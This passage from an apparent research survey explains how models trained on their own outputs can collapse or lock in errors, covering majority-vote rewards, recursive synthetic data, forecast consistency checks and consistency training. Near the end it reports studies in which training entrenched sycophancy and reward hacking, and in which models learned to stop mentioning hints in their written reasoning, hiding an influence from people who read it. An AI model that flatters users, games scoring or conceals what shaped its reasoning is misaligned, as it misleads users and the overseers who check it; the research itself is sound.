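The comparison of updates also excludes questions on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 questions in one batch. Correct labels produce no update on these questions because every sample gets the same reward. But if the samples are all wrong and differ from each other, a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. The cosines therefore provide little information about the questions furthest beyond the model's ability.

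Finally, Wilson and colleagues' runs were short. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, but its batches had 16 questions and Wilson and colleagues' had 256, so it had processed about as many questions by step 400 as theirs had by step 20. After step 15, the randomness of the majority-vote model's output rose sharply, and Wilson and colleagues didn't analyse what followed.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

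He et al. found that training on a larger collection of questions can be more dangerous, even though the cancellation of errors makes large and varied batches look safer. They trained a model for 600 steps on collections of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, always using 32 problems per step. Training was stable with collections of 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starting points, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

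Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Imagine N yes-or-no questions. The model's leaning on each question has one part that belongs to that question alone and one part that all the questions share, such as a general habit of saying yes. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on a question is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

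where p is the probability of "yes". This equals the change in p in the earlier example of a system that adopts the majority of three of its own samples, so it too pushes p away from 50%.

Suppose half of the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no". Their pushes on the shared part only approximately cancel, because the samples are random, so a slight tilt towards "yes" might appear. While most questions are undecided, with p between 21% and 79%, the tilt strengthens the pushes towards "yes" and weakens those towards "no", which makes the tilt grow. Once the questions have moved outside that range, the tilt shrinks.

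The outcome depends on which happens first. Each question's own part receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part collects signal from every question. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, and the tilt has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, it flips the questions that leaned towards "no", and the model then says "yes" to everything. Ding estimates that this happens when the number of questions exceeds

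N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F₀]).

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt, λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each question, F₀ is the push at the model's starting confidence, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Halving λ quadruples the critical number. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 75% of the time instead of 60%, the critical number is about 27 times as large. This fits He and colleagues' finding that less certain models collapse sooner.

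Ding tested the idea on a small network built like a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also became more common with more training questions. The theory was much worse at predicting individual runs, where it was right no more often than if it had predicted collapse every time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also argues that majority-vote rewards and shared weights lead to a single answer for every question, but calls this inevitable. In Ding's model, small collections of questions and confident models can avoid it.

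This helps to reconcile the collapses with Wilson and colleagues' result. Early in training, wrong majority answers differ from question to question, so their effects on the weights largely cancel, but a habit of answering 0 is rewarded on every question, so its effects add up. Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop too early to show whether the errors in a real language model start to add up in this way before it collapses.

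### What makes a small collection safe?

In an experiment by He and colleagues, one model was trained on only 32 questions, each shown 600 times. Its answers to every question soon became nearly unanimous, after which there was little left to reward. By the end of training, it had moved only half as far from the original model as one trained on 512 questions. The researchers suggest that it had learned isolated facts about the 32 questions without changing its general behaviour.

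Training can collapse even on a small collection of problems. Two of the three TTRL runs that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' tests used the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. The models in those two runs started with accuracies below 1%, so their majority answers were probably almost all wrong.

Training a model on problems where its majority answer is wrong doesn't always cause collapse either. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved. In a smaller test, they trained the model separately on six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and it began to answer two unseen problems correctly, the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the single-question runs. The model's highest-reward responses to those two problems already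 tended to be correct, so a general increase in confidence may have been enough to change its answers.

After the first 100 steps, none of the majority-vote labels on the 32 training problems was correct, yet agreement kept rising towards 100%. The model had improved on other problems while settling on wrong answers to these. This matters most when a model trains on the same questions that somebody wants answered, as in TTRL.

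## What happens when models learn from earlier models' answers?

Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Errors can also become stable without that reward, when each new model learns to imitate text written by the one before. Developers sometimes train on model-written text deliberately, but they can also do so by accident because the web contains more and more of it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when models are trained on earlier models' output. Rare content disappears in the early stage. By the late stage, the output often has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

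### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest case is a model that learns only the mean and variance (a measure of spread) of a bell curve. The first model fits a curve to 100 real measurements and draws 100 new numbers from that curve. The second model fits a curve to those numbers, and so on.

The standard fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. If each generation is fitted to 100 samples from the one before, the expected variance therefore falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

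Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in almost all the others shrinks. In the median run, the corrected variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations.

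The centre of the curve moves too, because each model's mean differs from the previous model's by a random amount. With the standard fit, the curve ends as a spike, typically one standard deviation of the original data away from the true mean. If real heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the last model might give everyone a height of 178 cm. This is a fixed point, since fitting a curve to 100 copies of one number returns that number.

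### From several answers to one

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 30%. The next model trains on 100 of its answers and reproduces their proportions exactly, and each later model learns from the one before it in the same way. The proportions drift at random until one answer disappears, after which no later model gives it.

The expected share of right answers stays at 70%, as in the urn model of debate, so the chain ends with only right answers 70% of the time and only wrong answers the other 30%. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of ending on an answer equals its original probability.

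With 1,000 such questions, all drifting independently, the last model would get about 700 right every time and 300 wrong every time. Its average accuracy would be the same as the first model's, but all its errors would be self-consistent. A majority vote over 101 samples from the first model would be right on almost every question, but the same vote over samples from the last model would be right on only about 70%, because its answers to each question no longer vary.

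Rare answers usually go first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

### Language models trained on their predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured its perplexity, which is its uncertainty about the next word in real text, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely words. Training on Wikipedia articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

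In one experiment, a language model wrote a new training set by continuing every passage in the original one, and each later model trained on its predecessor's continuations. With none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

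Two features of the design make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The prompts brought human text into every generation, which probably limited the damage. The models also produced text by searching for likely continuations, which over-represents common text even when the model is perfect (*ForTIFAI*, 2025).

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment without either feature. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and the training text lost 41% of its rare words. With 30% new human text in each generation, perplexity levelled off at 56.

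Selecting the model's most plausible text made the loss of rare words much worse. When Le kept only the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half.

Repeated training alone doesn't explain the decline. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained on their predecessors' text with models trained equally often on real text. By generation 5, the first group's perplexity was 2.13 times the second group's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

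### Learners who return to their prior

Unlike a learner that copies proportions, a Bayesian learner has expectations of its own, in the form of a prior probability for each hypothesis. It combines this prior with the data to get an updated probability, the posterior. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains of Bayesian learners with the same prior. In this process, called iterated learning, each learner sees data from the previous one, picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, and produces data for the next.

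For example, suppose every learner starts out 90% sure that a certain river flows north. The first hears one report from a witness who has seen the river, and each later learner hears one report from the learner before. Reports match the speaker's belief 95% of the time. A learner who hears "south" still gives "north" a probability of

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%,

and one who hears "north" gives it 99%. The table shows how often learners choose "north":

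| Learner | River flows south | River flows north |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 96% |
| 2 | 57% | 94% |
| 3 | 70% | 92% |
| 5 | 83% | 91% |
| 10 | 89% | 90% |

By the tenth learner, the answer reveals almost nothing about the river. Griffiths and Kalish prove that such chains always converge to the prior, provided that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. If one learner's hypothesis h follows the prior, the data d that it produces appear exactly as often as the next learner expects. Averaging the next learner's posterior over those data gives back the prior:

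Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h).

The prior is therefore a fixed point. The true direction of the river doesn't appear in this equation. It affects only the first report, while the prior affects every learner's choice.

Giving each learner more data slows convergence to the prior but doesn't prevent it if the amount stays fixed. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) gives a schedule of sample sizes that preserves the original information with high probability. Convergence can also help, since a chain with an accurate prior would recover from a false first report.

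This chain loses the truth but keeps some variety, because a tenth of the learners still choose "south". The result changes if learners always choose the likelier hypothesis. With 95% reliable reports, they believe whatever they hear, and the chain drifts towards an even split. With 85% reliable reports, "north" still has a 61% probability after a report of "south", so every learner chooses "north", whatever the witness saw. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a language model samples its answers or always chooses the likeliest one.

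In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for similar behaviour in two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained every generation from the same original model, which acts as a shared prior, and measured how systematically the text used similar grammatical forms for similar meanings. After ten generations, the score was 0.31 when the chain began with ordinary text. When it began with artificially regular text, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The similar endpoints fit the theory, but they concern grammar and don't show that factual answers also return to a prior.

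### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the worst results depend on throwing the original data away. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, then had each generation write as many new stories as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on unseen original stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, error stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

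The extra data didn't explain the difference. Models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the first model's expected error, the error after n generations is:

- nE if new data replace the old;
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E if data accumulate.

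After 100 generations, replacing the data gives 100 times the original squared error, while accumulating data gives 1.63 times. When data accumulate, the new data at generation i are only 1/i of the total, so their noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error, even though only 1% of the data are original by generation 100.

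The proof assumes that the original data contain only random noise. If they contain a systematic error, keeping them preserves that error too.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, but it compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. Accumulation performs badly by that standard. In the regression example, 100 generations' worth of real data would cut the error to about a hundredth of E, whereas accumulated synthetic data leave it at 1.63E. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the added data are much less useful than real data.

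*Position* (2025) argues that the dispute over model collapse depends heavily on definitions and on whether old data remain available. Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions of the term.

Researchers agree more about the effect of replacing old data with synthetic data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) treats loss of variance as inevitable if the replacement is complete. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises several studies in which keeping the old data and adding synthetic data to it prevented complete collapse.

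*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. In Le's tests on simple word-counting models, accumulation preserved all the rare words, but perplexity on human text rose by 30% to 40% over twelve generations.

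### When facts disappear but the text stays fluent

Perplexity and rare words don't show whether a model's answers are true. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested successive versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. Each version trained on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic.

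On one question, about Spanish motives in the Americas, the model first gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. When trained on 50% synthetic text, it had switched to "escaping oppression at home" by generation 4, and it gave this wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.92 in every later generation shown. With 100% synthetic text, the answers were nonsense by generation 4. The errors from partly synthetic training were more misleading because they still looked like good answers.

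An answer given with high confidence could still change in later generations. On a question about ancient India, the model trained on 25% synthetic text began with a wrong answer, then gave the right one with a probability above 0.99 in generations 4 and 6. By generation 11 it had returned to its original wrong answer.

These are selected examples from one small model, and the experiment had no comparison group trained only on human text. The models also began to favour particular answer options, so some wrong answers may reflect this general bias rather than false information learned about the subject.

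In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on answers to medical research questions, then on its own answers for three more generations. The average answer grew from 42 to 60 words. The share of diseases and chemicals named in its answers that also appeared in the supplied source text fell by 24 percentage points. With repeated training on human answers instead, that share rose by 9 points.

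The answers didn't become more repetitive, but the software blocked repeated three-token sequences, so this is weak evidence that they remained fluent. A term missing from the source text isn't necessarily false, since it might be a synonym, for example.

Le avoided such doubts by inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to one of 50 cities. The test recorded the city to which the model gave the highest probability, so even a model that had lost a fact gave an answer. When 30% of each generation's text was new and true, and every generation started again from the original OPT-125m, accuracy settled at 19%. It was 55% when all the text was new each time.

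In another version, people moved between generations, so an old answer could become false. Le describes the share q of facts that a model gets right by

next q = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q,

where φ is the chance that new text supplies a fact, σ the chance that copied text passes it on, and u the chance that it has changed. If φ is 0.2 and σ is 0.8, q settles at 56% when nothing changes. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 47%, and about 8% of answers are outdated. If φ is zero, q falls to zero.

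Le estimated φ and σ from the unchanging world, and the equations then predicted accuracy and outdated answers in the changing world with an average error of about 0.02. This worked only for the less frequently mentioned people and for models that restarted from OPT-125m.

Models that continued from their predecessor's weights remembered more of both true and outdated facts. With 30% new text and no changes to the facts, they reached 65% accuracy. When 40% of facts changed each generation, accuracy fell to 28%, and 21% of answers named a city where the person used to live. In those answers, the models converged on particular falsehoods by accurately copying old facts.

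False facts can also enter at the start. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that when a model writes training text without a source to check it against, a model trained on that text learns the made-up facts. The paper's method bases each fact to be learned on a Wikipedia passage.

The supply of new facts may depend on the models. Le imagines people who can either investigate a question, at a cost of 30% of what the right answer is worth, or ask a model for free. Those who ask repeat what the model told them, and the next model trains on their writing. While the model is right more than 70% of the time, people do better by asking, so fewer investigate and the model gets worse. Below 70%, more people investigate and the model improves, so its accuracy settles at 70%.

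If checking an answer costs people 5% of its value, and they investigate when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has tested this only in simulations, and the exact figures assume that everyone faces the same costs.

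## Do logical consistency checks measure accuracy, and does enforcing them raise it?

Le invented the facts in those experiments and could therefore count the models' wrong answers. Nobody can yet do that for a forecast about 2035. But the answers to related questions constrain each other. If a model gives a runner a 30% chance of winning a race and a 20% chance of finishing in the top three, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the result.

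Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. Suppose that whenever some questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent under this rule if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the race example, P is "winning implies finishing in the top three", and Q is "the probability of finishing in the top three is at least as high as the probability of winning". The true answers always satisfy Q, so a violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one. Passing the check doesn't prove that the answers are right. Fluri and colleagues compare it to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none.

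### Chess engines and early forecasts

The best chess programs play far better than people, so no human can say exactly how good a position is. But even a beginner can see that some positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in four ways that should leave the rating about the same:

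- **Mirroring:** White and Black swap positions, and the other player is to move.
- **Recommended move:** the program plays the move it considers best.
- **Forced move:** a player makes the only legal move.
- **Rotation:** the board is turned or flipped, in positions without pawns or castling.

The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount:

| Change | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
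|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Rotation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large failures were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the program lowered the chance to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

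Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate may only mean that the testing was not thorough enough.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models, now long outdated, for forecasts. These are the rates of "strong" violations:

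| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the first two rules, a gap of more than 20 percentage points counted as a strong violation. For the last, Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap, so anything over 4 points counted, which partly explains the high rates in that row. Later models do better on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested correctly handled events that exclude or include one another.

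GPT-3.5-turbo was also more consistent when it decided whether to grant bail. It refused bail to a suspect and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record in only 78 of 1,560 cases. Fluri and colleagues suggest that each case contained so few facts that the model could apply a simple rule. They add that such decisions aren't necessarily legally correct.

### Betting against a forecaster

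*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, and will bet at those odds. A bettor sells the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the event happens, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster spends $1.20 and gets back $1, losing 20 cents whatever happens. A guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

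If the prices never moved, the bettor could repeat the trade forever, and every inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore let the bettor's trades move the forecasts. A bettor who moves a forecast from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the statement turns out true and ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] if it turns out false. Moving both forecasts from 60% to 50% earns

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

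The profit is the same either way, because exactly one of the two statements is true. No other trade guarantees more, so the violation is 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60% produce a violation of about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but their violation is 0.057, because the same gap counts for more near 0% and 100%.

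Forecasts of 99% for an event and 1% for its negation have a violation of zero, even if the event doesn't happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, the 99% forecast scores 0.98, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25. A forecaster could be this wrong about every event and still pass every negation check.

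### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues needed many groups of related questions whose answers would soon be known. They generated them in four steps:

1. Collect 242 questions from forecasting websites, and have a language model write more from news articles. They used 1,000 of the news questions.
2. Have a language model combine the questions, for example turning A and B into "A and B" or "B, given A".
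3. Keep the combinations in which the original questions are most relevant to each other, and discard any whose logic is faulty.
4. Put each question to the forecaster separately.

All the events happened after the models' training data ended. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. The table shows how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

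| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, based on statistical tests, gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The error rate on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency therefore seems to provide information beyond general ability, but how much depends on the measure.

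The checks may differ partly because some are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails the first check in the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%, but it also answers 50% for "A and B".

These correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters. They also compare forecasters with each other, so they don't show that a forecaster's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

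Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of events, with no reward for consistency. The model's arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, although it got worse at negation.

### Removing the inconsistencies

If accurate forecasters tend to be consistent, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model a question and some related questions, finds the most profitable trade a bettor could make against the answers, and uses the price after that trade as its forecast. If the model gave 60% for both a question and its negation, the program would answer 50%.

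Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 80% and its negation 40%. The second forecast implies 60% for the event. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. ArbitrageForecaster takes the square root of their product, 2.45, which corresponds to a probability of 71%. If the true probability was 80%, the averaging made the first forecast worse. Checking that the two probabilities sum to 100% shows that the forecasts conflict, but not which one is more accurate.

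One adjustment may not make the answers consistent. If three successive rewordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, averaging each neighbouring pair gives about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the program repeatedly to its own output. They proved that if the probabilities settle strictly between 0% and 100%, this fixed point obeys the rule. A fixed point can still be wrong, though. For example, if the model gives 90% to every wording of a question whose true probability is 10%, then 90% is a fixed point from the start.

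They tried the program on GPT-4o mini, with up to four rounds of adjustment. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds, where lower numbers are better:

| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
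| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Under the expected-evidence rule, the forecast for A must equal the average of the forecasts for A if B happens and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. Each round brings in a new event B, so the program uses more of the information in the model. This may be why the program also improved results on most of the other checks. However, Paleka and colleagues conclude that it did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it didn't enforce.

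Enforcing negation more than doubled violations of the rule for P(A and B), from 0.062 to 0.131. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives A 50%, B given A 40%, and both together 20%, which is consistent. Its negations of the first two are also right, but it gives "not both" 60% when it should be 80%. The program leaves the first two forecasts alone and moves "both" from 20% to 29%. The forecasts now satisfy negation, but the forecast for "both" no longer equals 50% × 40%.

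Enforcing all ten rules at once might avoid this, but Paleka and colleagues found it too expensive. One round would take 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴, which would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem with prompting. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Strong rewording violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

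*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy from adjusting related forecasts together, using the model's written reasoning as well as its probabilities. The reasoning could help because it may show which of two conflicting forecasts has better support, something the probabilities alone cannot do.

### Training on a model's own deductions

Instead of adjusting answers afterwards, developers can train a model to be logically consistent. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a model generate its own training data:

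1. The model writes some initial claims, called seeds.
2. It writes statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true, looking at one statement at a time.
4. A program finds the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no contradiction.
5. The model trains on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also learns to call the others false.

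For example, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

- "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the seed): 60%
- "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney" (implied): 10%
- "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (contradictory): 90%

If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the best labels score 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability of being true.

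The correction works because the model was right about the other two statements. If it had given them probabilities of 90% and 10% instead, the false labels would have scored 0.486 and the true ones 0.004. The model would then have trained on the claims that Sydney is the capital and that parliament meets there.

On a set of factual claims, this training raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without step 4, accuracy was 77.5%, which suggests that the logic helped. But training on the seeds alone, with no deductions, reached 80.0%, and the results varied by several points between runs.

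A second test used pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But the published figures imply that the share in which it called both false rose from about 18% to 28%, so some of the improvement came from saying "false" more often. A version trained only with contradictions called both claims true in 12.0% of pairs, but it was slightly less accurate than the full method (72.0% against 73.0%).

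Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training on deductions raises accuracy under two conditions. The model's seeds must be correct with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct seed must multiply the chance of answering a related question correctly by at least 1/p\*. For instance, if p\* is 80% and the model has a 60% chance of answering the related question correctly, a correct seed must raise that chance to at least 75%. Accuracy then doesn't fall even if wrong seeds always lead to wrong answers, because 0.8 × 75% is 60%. The proof leaves out step 4, so the guarantee depends on the seeds being mostly correct, not on the consistency check.

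Deductive closure training also spreads falsehoods when the facts it starts from are false. In another experiment, researchers gave the model false facts and asked questions whose answers followed from them. With ten such facts, the model gave the answer they implied 0.7% of the time after ordinary training and 41.7% of the time after the best version of deductive closure training.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant wording

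Consistency can also mean giving the same answer when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Models often fail at this when a user states an opinion, a fault known as sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a method that Chua and colleagues introduced. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, then added a user's preference for a wrong answer and trained the model to give its original answer anyway.

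The table shows how often each model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU questions without any suggestion:

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
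| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Accuracy on neutral questions barely changed, as expected, because the training target is the model's own answer to them. If a model is wrong on 20% of neutral questions, perfect training of this kind makes it wrong on the same 20% whatever the user says, even when the user suggests the right answer.

The source of the target answers matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also warn that the method assumes the model already behaves well on neutral prompts, and that it could otherwise make the model "consistently *unsafe*". In a related experiment on harmful requests, they avoided this by keeping only the examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

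Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the neutral answers are already faulty. They trained faults into models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the method above and a variant that matches the model's internal activations. To make models sycophantic, they trained them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too.

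The method above increased sycophancy by an average of 10 percentage points, and the activation variant increased it by 19. Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to neutral prompts were often already sycophantic, so training reinforced the sycophancy. The same methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 49 and 55 points, respectively.

They suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to another and strengthens those that stay the same. But part of the benefit may not come from consistency, since training models on their own most likely answers, without comparing or selecting any, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. The harm may also be smaller in finished chat models, since consistency training left sycophancy almost unchanged on average in Llama models already trained to follow instructions.

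Other recent methods also take their targets from the model. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains a model so that its output when applying several rules at once agrees with its verdicts on each rule separately. Those separate verdicts come from two samples per rule, drawn from the model before training, so a wrong verdict can become part of the target.

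When a model's answers conflict, it is sometimes unclear which one should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states correctly predict its behaviour. If a model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training can remove the contradiction either by making the model refuse or by making it state a more permissive rule.

Training can also hide an influence without removing it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, applied Chua and colleagues' method to two models that wrote out their reasoning. Afterwards, when a hint in the prompt still changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint much less often. It had learned to copy neutral answers, which never mentioned a hint because they were written for prompts without one. Anyone who read the reasoning to check for outside influence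 would therefore find less evidence of it.

Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model chooses the hinted answer with and without the hint. If it does so 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without, training rewards it for moving towards 5% and does not constrain its reasoning. This reduced the influence of unfamiliar kinds of hint at least as well as the older method and largely preserved mentions of the hint. The 5% target still comes from the model's own answers without the hint, so if the hinted answer is right, training moves the model away from it.

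## What makes a stable set of answers a true one?

Consistency training takes its targets from the model's own answers, so the answers it settles on can be false. Three conditions together guarantee that a fixed point is true:

- Questions that need no subanswers get correct answers from something outside the loop, such as a measurement or a reliable record.
- Whenever the subanswers are correct, the answering rule combines them into a correct answer.
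- Every chain of subquestions ends.

The proof is another induction on depth. At depth 0, all the answers are correct. If all the answers below depth n are correct, the rule builds each answer at depth n from correct subanswers, so that answer is correct too.

If the simple answers are correct and the steps for combining answers are sound, the true set of answers is a fixed point. If every chain of subquestions also ends, it is the only one. Chains don't have to end if something else rules out a second fixed point. Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path task contained a loop, for example, but its only stable distances were the true ones.

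### Removing each condition

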